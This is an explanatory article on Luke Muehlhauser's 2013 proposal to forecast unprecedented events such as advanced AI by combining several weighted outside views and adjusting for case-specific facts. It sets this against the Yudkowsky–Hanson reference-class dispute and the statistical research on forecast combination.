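# Luke Muehlhauser's "Model Combination and Adjustment": forecasting from several outside views

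## The 2013 post and the dispute over the outside view

Model combination and adjustment is a method for forecasting events with few or no close precedents. The forecaster picks several sets of past cases that each resemble the event in some respect, makes a forecast from each set, and combines the forecasts, giving more weight to the sets that seem more relevant. The forecaster then adjusts the result for known facts about the event that the sets leave out. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the method on 17 July 2013 in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post addressed an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the same institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been having since 2005. They disagreed about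 how much people can learn from past events about the arrival of machines more intelligent than people.

### Inside views and outside views

A forecaster who takes an inside view reasons about how the particular case works, while one who takes an outside view looks at how similar cases turned out and ignores the details of this one. The past cases that the forecaster treats as similar are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives an example. Someone who expects to finish a fifth of a project each day will forecast five days on an inside view. If all their earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, an outside view gives about thirty days.

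The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) used them to explain why organisations plan so badly. It argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics. Its best-known illustration is a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making. Someone asked a member of the team how comparable groups had fared. He said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten (the blog post *Major projects*, 2013, reproduces his answer). He also thought his own team slightly below average in resources and potential. The work took eight years, as a reader noted in a comment on *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a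 LessWrong post about the episode.

Experiments support the same conclusion. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes one in which people who first planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, which was also when they remembered finishing similar work in the past. Nobody in the dispute that followed doubted these results, but they concern tasks that people repeat under much the same conditions, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how far the lesson applies beyond such tasks.

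### Rival reference classes for advanced AI

Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued the point in October 2005, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, so that each past case is like another draw from the same process, and he knew of no past situations similar enough to AI. Hanson thought that condition far too strict. He proposed collecting every past prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event, recording how often the events happened and how long they took, and running a regression on other features of the predictions.

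Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who invents a class after framing the question will shape it to suit the conclusion. No ready-made list of such predictions exists, so the forecaster would also have to decide what counts as an instance, and would tend to remember the instances that fit. The class of curriculum projects had worked because it was obvious beforehand. Hanson, replying in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), granted that people can bias an analysis by leaving out inconvenient cases, but held that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He compared crude outside views to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition although the world is not linear. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because linear models did well on judgements that experts make repeatedly, and Yudkowsky had already accepted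 outside views for such cases.

In 2008 Hanson proposed a reference class for the "singularity", a loose name for a sudden speed-up of technological or economic change. The class was past jumps in the rate of growth, which came with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. By Hanson's figures, as quoted by Yudkowsky, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each mode of growth was therefore about 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 15 years by factors in that range gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reports that Hanson's 2008 estimate was a week to a month, and cites an earlier Hanson paper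 for a range of a month to a year. Estimates from this one reference class have therefore ranged from a week to a year. Hanson called the evidence for the oldest transitions very speculative in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

Others started from different reference classes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why his chart continued the same trend after a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, up to the point where it matched a billion of them. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. A LessWrong poster called taw put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, a class with "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky showed that he could also construct a class, one whose earlier members were the origin of life and the start of design by human minds instead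 of evolution.

| Proposed by | Reference class | What the class implies for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Jumps in growth: brains, humans, farming, industry | Another jump, across the whole economy, to a doubling time of weeks or months |
| Kurzweil | Technologies that follow Moore's Law | The same exponential trend, continuing past human-level machines |
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | No such event |
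| Yudkowsky (to make a point) | The origin of life; human design after evolution | A break so large that extrapolating from the past looks absurdly cautious |

Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes its own class and neither can show that its class is the right one. His 2010 post points out that hindsight does not settle the dispute. If an AI improves itself rapidly in one place, people will say that the event resembled the origin of life. If the whole world economy speeds up, they will say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, that it resembled the apocalypse of Daniel. The same kind of dispute arose in the comments under the post. Hanson took previous examples of contact as the obvious class for a first meeting with aliens, and Yudkowsky asked why the obvious class was not the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances. *Contrarianism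 and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post of November 2009, had already noted that the problem goes away only when the parties agree on a class in advance, as they reasonably can for the costs of public projects.

### Yudkowsky's complaints and Hanson's defence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine able to design better machines could set off a chain of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind. In it, Yudkowsky makes three complaints about using outside views on this question.

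One is that surface trends break when their causes change. He takes this argument, known as the Lucas critique, from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, in years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed tried to lower unemployment instead, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that anyone forecasting the effect of a new policy should model the preferences, technology and constraints that produce a regularity, because the regularity may not hold under that policy.

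Yudkowsky applies it to Moore's Law. Human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, double computer speeds about every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and computer speed would become infinite after 36 months. Let *y* be the time that passes for the engineers, and let computer speed grow as *e^y*. If the engineers think at the speed of their computers, then *dy/dt = e^y*. This gives *y* = −log(*c* − *t*) and a computer speed of 1/(*c* − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches the constant *c*.

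Yudkowsky does not believe the number, but he still thinks that researchers who can speed up their own thinking should make chips faster than the old trend predicts. Minds running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts that they would still need 18 months for their next generation of hardware. He calls this kind of reasoning the weak inside view, in which the forecaster uses a causal picture of an unprecedented event to draw only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. He has an imagined opponent object that people measure transistors per chip every year, whereas nobody measures the "difficulty" of chip design or the stock of "knowledge", and that other invented quantities might give quite different answers.

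Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who takes an outside view of the question uses a different reference class and gets a different answer. People disagree about causes too, but he thinks he knows how to examine a proposed cause by looking at it more closely, asking how simple and regular it is, and checking it against the evidence. He knows of no such procedure for two people who hold rival reference classes. His remaining complaint is that the answers are too precise. He thinks nobody knows enough to say that the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year. He admits that this objection is suspect, since it amounts to saying that because he does not know, nobody else can.

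Hanson's defence is that people should test new mechanisms and theories on familiar problems, where mistakes soon show, before applying them to remote ones. Such ideas are "way too easy" to generate, he wrote in 2008. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* applies this argument to AI. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small project's machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world within perhaps a weekend. That would be a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. Dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but there have been only three such rises. One more factor, such as a machine's ability to redesign its own mind, is therefore unlikely to cause another, unless the economics of growth gives some reason to think that factor special. Hanson denied ever claiming that there was one true analogy. He called the past jumps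 a "useful if weak" guide, and asked forecasters to prefer categories that a substantial community of researchers has already found useful on related problems.

By then, neither man was defending the crude position the other had attacked. Hanson had already objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, that he had never used his reference class to close the discussion, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Yudkowsky accepted that his own model gave no numbers. They still disagreed about which kind of evidence should dominate when the two views conflict. A long record of use does not settle this, because economists tested their concepts of growth in economies run by human minds, and Yudkowsky was asking whether those concepts would still apply if the minds changed.

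### What the post proposes

Muehlhauser begins by saying that an outside view works best when the cases in the reference class have a causal structure similar to that of the thing being forecast, and an inside view works best when the forecaster understands the causal structure well and knows of few similar cases. For example, someone planning a fairly ordinary textbook should look at how long other textbooks took. Someone asking which spacecraft design will first land people on the moon should work through the engineering, and Muehlhauser adds an example from the history of computer chips.

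The division follows Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue in which Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and dismisses every difference that Phaecrinon points out as mere inside view. Phaecrinon answers that the inside view can be trusted where engineers routinely predict results with great precision, and the outside view where people have done the same kind of task many times and their forecasts are usually too hopeful. Neither is reliable where people can't agree on what resembles what, such as whether life is like sleep or like a candle that burns out. Plato has a fair reply, which is that engineers deserve trust because their calculations have a record of success. That record is itself an outside view, and a causal argument about something wholly new doesn't have one.

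Muehlhauser's method is meant for events whose causes are unusual and poorly understood. He presents Yudkowsky's weak inside view and Hanson's preference for tested abstractions without choosing between them. He notes that both men had warned against relying entirely on a single reference class, and infers that a forecaster should use several, weighting each by its relevance. He cites in support the researcher Paul Christiano's warning about brittle arguments, Holden Karnofsky's habit of investigating things from "many different angles", Jonah Sinick's case for "many weak arguments" and Nate Silver's election forecasts. Statisticians call this model combination, and they have studied it far more rigorously than these writers had.

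Muehlhauser's example is a first-time visitor to San Francisco predicting which restaurant's food they will most enjoy. Yelp reviews give one outside view, a friend's opinion gives another, and the visitor's usual liking for Asian food gives a third. The visitor weights each by how reliably it tends to predict enjoyment, combines them, and chooses Osha Thai.

Combining classes in this way partly answers two of Yudkowsky's complaints. People who disagree about which class is correct can argue over weights instead, and combining classes that point to different outcomes produces a wider, more modest forecast than any one class alone. But weighting does not remove another difficulty he raised. Some past processes grew exponentially, some faster and some slower, and he denied that nature picks AI's growth curve at random from among them. Each past case has its own causes and carries information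 about them, so he wanted one causal model that would fit all the cases. On that view, a weighted average of reference classes discards the most useful information about them, which is why they differ. Averaging also doesn't help with the Lucas critique if the same change in causes undermines every class.

The second half of the method partly addresses that problem. Muehlhauser says an inside view can sometimes improve the forecaster's combined judgement. Suppose that before dinner someone gives the visitor a first taste of the fruit *Synsepalum dulcificum*. It contains miraculin, a molecule that binds to the taste buds and makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the three outside views accounted for this. The visitor now predicts that Osha Thai will disappoint, and decides to try tabasco sauce instead to find out whether it tastes like doughnut glaze. The forecaster might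 also adjust, he says, because the combination may have failed to capture their prior expectation, for instance of how enjoyable restaurant food is in general.

Muehlhauser says the forecaster must know something about the phenomenon and be "very careful" at this step. His example easily meets these conditions, because biochemists understand miraculin and its effect is large, specific and short. The weights are also easy to set, because anyone who eats out has had many chances to learn how far to trust reviews and friends. A forecaster of advanced AI has no comparable record for setting the weights, and no mechanism as well understood as miraculin. Muehlhauser gives no formula for the weights or limit on the size of the adjustment. He argues for the method by analogy with fields where combining already works, and he did not test it on forecasts of unprecedented events.

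Muehlhauser ends the post by asking people to write "an outside view" or "some outside views" instead of "the outside view". He argues that the definite article privileges one reference class, which can make people overconfident in it and neglect their uncertainty about which model to use. He adds that it tends to stop conversation, while referring to several outside views makes it easier for people to discuss how much weight each deserves and what each implies. One reader compared the proposed wording to mathematicians' use of "an algebraic closure", which keeps them from forgetting that they have made a choice. Daniel Kokotajlo later went further and proposed dropping the term "outside view".

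Muehlhauser had cited 2007 work by Stahlberg and colleagues to show that small changes in language can improve thinking. The work reported that gender-neutral language reduces male bias in people's associations. About seven years after the post appeared, a commenter warned that this research "probably didn't survive the replication crisis", the discovery that many published psychology findings fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. The commenter judged the work by the poor record of priming and association studies in general, which is itself an outside view, and had not looked for a failed replication of this particular work. Neither of Muehlhauser's two reasons for the change depends on the finding.

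## Why combining forecasts works, and how to set the weights

Statisticians had been studying how to combine forecasts for more than forty years when Muehlhauser recommended it. In 1969 J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each set to decide its weight. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, which Granger included in a 2001 volume of his papers, they reported that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set. (The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome.)

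Bates and Granger wrote that most statisticians and businessmen who have two forecasts of the same event try to find the better one and discard the other. This may suit someone who mainly wants to analyse the problem, but it is unwise for someone who wants a good forecast, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the variables. Bates and Granger warned that in the second case, combining the two does not always improve on the better forecast.

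### When a weighted average beats its best member

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², where a smaller variance means a more accurate forecast, and ρ is the correlation between them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the variance of a combination that puts weight *w* on the first forecast and 1 − *w* on the other:

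*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

The variance is smallest when

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Take error variances of 4 and 9. The table gives the error variance of each combination.

| Correlation between errors | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Best weights | Best weight on the better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.75 | 3.86 | 86% |
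| 0.67 | 4 | 5.25 | 4 | 100% |

When the errors are uncorrelated, even a plain average beats the better forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.5, the plain average is worse than the better forecast, and the best possible weights improve on the better forecast by only about 4%. At a correlation of two-thirds, the worse forecast adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives the worse forecast a negative weight, so the forecaster would subtract part of it.

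Adding more forecasts does not solve this problem. If *n* forecasts all have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their plain average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts gives a variance of 3, averaging ten gives 2.2, and the variance stays above 2 however many are averaged. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 works, cites a similar finding about human judges, that most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasts, although another researcher advised consulting between six and twenty people.

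Reference classes that overlap therefore add little to one another, and five of them provide much less evidence than five independent ones would. Hanson bases his forecast about advanced AI on past jumps in growth and Kurzweil bases his on Moore's Law, but the more recent jumps and all of Moore's Law come from economies in which people did the research. If machines that do research would change the pattern, both forecasts will probably miss in the same direction.

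### The forecast combination puzzle

Clemen called the evidence that combining improves accuracy "virtually unanimous". Researchers have found it much harder to show that carefully chosen weights help. The formula for the best weight requires the variances and the correlation, which forecasters have to estimate from past errors. With these estimates, the weighted forecast is often no more accurate than a plain average, and sometimes less accurate. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

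An early example came from the M-competitions, forecasting contests organised by Spyros Makridakis. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, holding back the last observations of each series to score the forecasts. A simple average of six methods did better overall than any of the six, and better than a weighted average of the same six that took account of how their past errors varied together.

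The usual explanation is error in estimating the weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, estimating it increases the combination's variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the uncorrelated example above, the best weights give a variance 0.48 lower than equal weights do. If errors are normal and independent from case to case, estimating the weight from *n* past cases adds 2.77/(*n* − 2) to the variance, so the forecaster needs eight past cases before estimated weights beat equal weights. The two forecasts in that example differ a great deal in quality. If their variances were 4 and 5, the combination's variance would be 2.22 with the best weights and 2.25 with equal weights, and the forecaster would need more than 80 past cases to gain anything from estimating.

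This also explains the advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. Clemen reports that the advice comes from a 1974 finding by Newbold and Granger, which later work confirmed. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, ignoring the correlation would put 69% of the weight on the better forecast and give a variance of 4.05. That is slightly worse than using the better forecast alone, but much closer to the best possible 3.86 than the plain average's 4.75, and the forecaster has one fewer quantity to estimate.

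*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that changes in the world tend to hurt sophisticated weightings more than the plain average, because weights that suited the old conditions may not suit the new ones. This is close to the Lucas critique that Yudkowsky used against outside views. It is a reason to prefer equal weights to estimated ones, but the forecasts themselves may also become less accurate when conditions change.

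Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests can seldom detect differences between weightings. In one set of simulations, where the best weight on one of two forecasts was 25%, they tested whether weights estimated from the data beat equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected a difference less than half the time. They blame the standard procedure of fitting each model first and choosing the weights afterwards, because variation from fitting the models can hide the effect of the weights. Fitting the models and weights together, where possible, removes the problem, as it did in their example using daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. So when estimated weights fail to beat the plain average, that is weak evidence that the plain average is best.

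Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, object more directly to recommending equal weights for everything. A combination can beat all the individual forecasts when each one misses something, but it can at best match a forecast that is already about as good as any can be. In their example, one forecast uses the variable that drives the outcome and the other ignores it. The plain average responds to the variable only half as strongly as it should, and more data doesn't correct this. They add that researchers have usually screened out poor forecasts before averaging the rest, and that people tend not to emphasise the plain average when it does badly.

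The M4 competition, with 100,000 series, produced evidence in favor of both simple combinations and estimated weights. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. But the method that came second overall learned from the whole collection how to weight nine models according to 42 features of a series, which might describe its trend or seasonal pattern, for example. Estimated weights can do very well when there are thousands of similar problems to learn them from.

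Researchers still have not settled how to set the weights. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) argues for weighting stock analysts' forecasts unequally because analysts differ in expertise, methods and access to information. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), which covers forecasts of how far shares will outperform safe assets, again identifies estimation error as the weakness of theoretically optimal weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes the poor record of Bates and Granger's weights and proposes using past errors to correct the combined forecast itself. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), researchers trained a neural network to estimate the best weights, using simulated series that mixed two standard kinds of model in known proportions. All of these methods apply to quantities that forecasters predict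 repeatedly.

### Why the post says "combination"

In a technical note in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser says he deliberately chose the term "model combination" over "model averaging". The post links to *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), which explains the difference.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the true one. It allows for uncertainty about which model is true, but assumes that exactly one is. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to a single model as data accumulate. Monteith and colleagues give the example of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. If all the classifiers start out equally probable, one that gets *r* of *n* cases right and has an error rate ε receives a weight proportional to (1 − ε)^*r* × ε^(*n* − *r*).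 On 100 cases, a classifier with 95% accuracy gets 17 times the weight of one with 94%, although it got only one more case right. On 1,000 cases with the same accuracies, the ratio would exceed a trillion.

Bayesian model combination applies the same reasoning to mixtures of models. Monteith and colleagues took ten decision trees and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which produced 59,049 possible weightings. They weighted each mixture by how probable the data made it. They compared the method with Bayesian model averaging and two common ways of combining classifiers. In bagging, each tree trains on a random resample of the data and has one vote. In boosting, later trees train more heavily on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and more accurate trees get more weight.

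| Method | Mean accuracy over 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model combination | 83.93% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |

The abstract says that even the simplest version of combination outperforms bagging and boosting. Its mean accuracy was higher than theirs, but its lead was statistically significant only over Bayesian model averaging and the single tree. A refined way of sampling the weights raised the mean to 84.02% and made the lead over bagging significant, but not the lead over boosting. Four of the fifty data sets account for about two-thirds of the gap between combination and Bayesian model averaging.

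Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers built a problem that only one component of a small neural network could solve exactly. Bayesian model averaging does well when one of the models is the true one, and here its error was 0.006, compared with 0.071 for bagging.

It seldom makes sense to assume that one reference class is the correct one. Nobody thinks that the arrival of advanced AI is another case of farming or of the origin of life. Assigning each class a probability of being correct revives the question behind reference class tennis, which is which class is the right one. In practice, though, the distinction between Bayesian model averaging and model combination matters less for a unique event than for a classifier. Bayesian model averaging puts nearly all the weight on one model because it uses data to score the models. Without such data, the weights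 stay where the forecaster first set them, and the result is an ordinary weighted average.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Even forecasters who agree on the classes and weights can get different answers, because there is more than one way to average. Suppose that three reference classes imply probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60% for some event, and that the forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers are invented. Averaging the probabilities gives

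0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 20.5%

The forecaster could instead average the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. The three log-odds are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, and their weighted average is −1.81, which converts back to about 14%.

The rules differ most when one class gives an extreme probability. If the 5% becomes 0.1%, averaging probabilities still gives 18%, but averaging log-odds gives about 2%. A probability of zero has a log-odds of minus infinity, so any class that implies zero makes the whole forecast zero, however small its weight. For example, taw's class of beliefs in the coming of a new world has a 0% success rate. A forecaster who took that rate at face value and averaged log-odds would have to conclude that advanced AI will never bring about a new world. Averaging probabilities would only reduce the estimate in proportion to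 the weight on taw's class.

A similar choice arises with forecasts of dates. Suppose one class implies that something will happen in 10 years, give or take 2, and another implies 30 years, give or take 2. Mixing the two distributions equally gives a forecast with two peaks, a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of about 10. The forecaster could instead average the quantiles, by taking the date by which each class gives a 10% chance and averaging the two, then doing the same for 20%, and so on. This gives 20 years, give or take 2, which is a confident forecast of a date that is very unlikely under both classes.

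Wang and colleagues explain that mixing distributions adds the disagreement between forecasts to the spread of the result. This can leave the forecaster underconfident even when each forecast was well calibrated, meaning that events occurred as often as its probabilities implied, so some researchers prefer to average quantiles. The added spread can help when the original forecasts were overconfident. Muehlhauser doesn't specify a rule in his post, but mixing seems the better default for rival reference classes, since their disagreement is often the most important thing the forecaster knows. Mixing also best answers Yudkowsky's complaint that outside views are too precise.

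### Weights without a track record

Bates and Granger had past errors for each airline forecast, and the M-competitions held back data from every series to test forecasts against. A forecaster predicting a unique event has neither, so they can't estimate the variance of the errors, let alone their correlation.

Wang and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Derek Bunn in 1975, that performs well when there is little past data. It weights each forecast by its probability of being the most accurate. The forecaster starts with subjective probabilities and updates them as outcomes arrive, so the weights depend entirely on judgement until the first outcome.

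A base rate can mislead because the class has few members or because its members differ from the case in question. A forecaster can calculate the likely error from the first source but has to judge the second. Suppose that an event occurred in 20% of 40 loosely similar cases and in 50% of 4 closely similar ones. Sampling error contributes a variance of about 0.004 for the large class and 0.083 for the small one. Suppose also that the forecaster judges that each class's true rate might differ from the probability in the present case by 20 percentage points for the large class and 10 for the small one. Squaring these differences and adding them to the sampling variances gives total variances of about 0.044 and 0.093. Weighting by the inverse of the variance puts 68% on the large class and gives a forecast of 30%. If the forecaster had chosen 30 points instead of 20 for the large class, the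 weights would be about equal and the forecast would be 35%. The forecaster cannot use past data on the event itself to tell which judgement is right.

Equal weights may not suit reference classes for advanced AI, even though the research on the puzzle seems to recommend them. They did well with forecasts that researchers or professional forecasters had already screened, and nobody has screened these reference classes in that way. Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the forecaster draws up the list. For example, counting farming and industry as two classes instead of one doubles the weight of past economic growth relative to the other classes.

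Muehlhauser's only evidence from forecasts about world affairs is a line on the political psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. The best forecasters in the study were the "foxes", who draw on many models rather than one big idea, and Muehlhauser says they tended to combine outside views. Political forecasting is closer to his hard cases than forecasting airline passenger numbers is, since political events also have complex causes and imperfect precedents. But Tetlock compared experts who already thought in different ways rather than assigning some of them to combine reference classes, so the foxes may have done better for other reasons, such as greater caution or readiness to change their minds. He could also identify the best forecasters only because he had many forecasts with known outcomes to score.

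## How inside knowledge enters the forecast

A forecaster who follows Muehlhauser's method uses knowledge of the particular case twice, first to choose and weight the reference classes and then to adjust the combined forecast. Muehlhauser describes only the adjustment as an inside view.

### Choosing the classes

In the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a reader asked whether combining many outside views amounts to using an inside view. Another reader said it does, as does picking one outside view because it gives the answer you like. Hanson, for example, needs some idea of why farming raised the growth rate before he can say that advanced AI resembles it. A third reader replied that this is a problem only when forecasters can choose their reference classes freely. If they decided which outside views to consult before formulating the question, the combined forecast would be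 less arbitrary.

Fixing the list of reference classes beforehand stops people from picking classes to suit a conclusion, which Yudkowsky feared in 2005. But whoever draws up the list still has to judge which similarities matter. Fixing the list also suits people who forecast many questions by a standard procedure better than people who have argued about one question for years and already know what each class implies.

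Kahneman and Tversky recognised in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that an expert will usually think of several reference classes. A publisher estimating a book's sales could compare it with books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The widest class has the most data, but its members may be too varied. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may sell far more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested forecasting a different quantity. Development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but the percentages by which projects exceed their budgets are easier to compare, because they depend on how realistic the planners were. A forecaster who notices this uses knowledge of why projects overrun to find a better outside view.

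David Manheim argued more generally, in the 2020 LessWrong post *Multitudinous outside views*, that people's models of the world determine which reference classes look relevant to them. Manheim is a "superforecaster", the name Tetlock's Good Judgment Project gave to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers.

One of Manheim's examples is the price of Tesla shares six months ahead. Over the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000 about 90% of the time, but it was now $1,800, so that range was a poor guide. All shares would be a worse guide, and car makers' shares worse still. Only a few shares had risen ninefold in a year, and those companies were very different from Tesla. Manheim would instead look at option prices to see how far traders expect the share price to move. A forecaster would think of this only if they already believed that markets are roughly rational.

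He also considers how long Kim Jong-un, the ruler of North Korea, will live. Male life expectancy there is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The forecaster could instead use a reference class of dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. Kim is the only member of the last class. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different models of what ends a ruler's life.

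When a reader pointed him to the 2013 post, Manheim said he didn't think he had seen it, and that it covered "basically all" of what he had wanted to say and a bit more. He still thought weights were the wrong focus. Someone who models share prices as a random walk, in which each move is independent of earlier ones, needs a base rate for the size of the moves rather than for the price. The choice of similar shares to take that rate from then matters much less. In difficult domains, he expected combining causal understanding with reference classes to work better than only choosing the classes more carefully.

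Manheim's evidence is his own experience. He recalls easily beating superforecasters who built models from past share prices, because he used the probabilities implied by options prices. But he also described cases where causal models made forecasts worse. People who forecast COVID deaths by extending a trend knew their method was crude and left room for error. Some then switched to an epidemiological model, ran it 100 times with different transmission rates, and trusted the narrow range of outcomes too much. When schools reopened or people became more cautious, the model's assumptions no longer held. Causal models of unprecedented events are likely to have the same weakness, and forecasters of those events have no options prices to use instead.

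Facts about the case can enter the forecast through either the choice of reference class or the adjustment. Another reader of Manheim's post described a dispute on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether a well-known woman of 58, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the start of 2021. One forecaster started from the 0.3% death rate for American women of that age and argued that the evidence could not justify raising it to 10%, which would require evidence about 37 times more likely if she was going to die than if she was not. The reader objected to the starting class because most of her risk did not come from natural causes. A forecaster who started from deaths among high-profile prisoners would need a much smaller adjustment.

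### Adjusting the combined forecast

Bayes' rule provides a formula for the adjustment if the forecaster can say how much likelier the evidence is when the event is coming than when it isn't. The forecaster multiplies the odds of the event by that ratio. The invented three-class example above gave a combined probability of 20.5%. Suppose that the forecaster then learns something three times likelier if the event is coming:

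odds before = 0.205 / 0.795 = 0.258

odds after = 3 × 0.258 = 0.774

probability after = 0.774 / 1.774 = 44%

The ratio matters as much as the choice of classes. A ratio of two would give a forecast of 34%, and a ratio of five would give 56%. Researchers can measure the ratio for a medical test by testing many people with and without the disease, but a forecaster has to estimate it by judgment for a unique event.

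The calculation also assumes that the evidence has not already affected the 20.5%. Suppose the forecaster knew about it from the start and, because of it, gave the class that implies 60% a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the class that implies 5% a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The combined forecast would then be 37%. Tripling the odds would raise it to 64%, but only by counting the same evidence twice. The forecaster can avoid this by setting the weights before looking at the details of the case, or by writing down which facts each weight already reflects.

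A forecaster should adjust the base rate only for facts that set the case apart from the rest of its class. A curriculum-writing team's enthusiasm is no reason to expect it to finish early if earlier teams were just as enthusiastic, because the base rate already includes the effect of enthusiasm.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that limits how far the forecast can move from the base rate. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates its average and spread, and then makes an intuitive estimate for the case. Next, the expert judges how closely such estimates tend to match outcomes, expressed as a correlation ρ. The last step moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

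corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. The expert thinks they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this to a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected estimate of 8,800. If the expert could do so only 60% of the time, the correlation would be 0.2 and the estimate 5,600.

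Muehlhauser starts from the reference classes and adjusts for the facts of the case, while Kahneman and Tversky adjust an intuitive estimate towards the class. The starting point can affect the result, because people tend to adjust too little. Kahneman and Tversky noted that planners who add an allowance for delays usually stay too close to the original plan.

Knowledge of the case also reduces uncertainty by less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. If the correlation ρ is 0.4, the range is still 92% as wide. A correlation of 0.6 moves the forecast for the book more than halfway from 4,000 to 12,000, but the range is 80% as wide.

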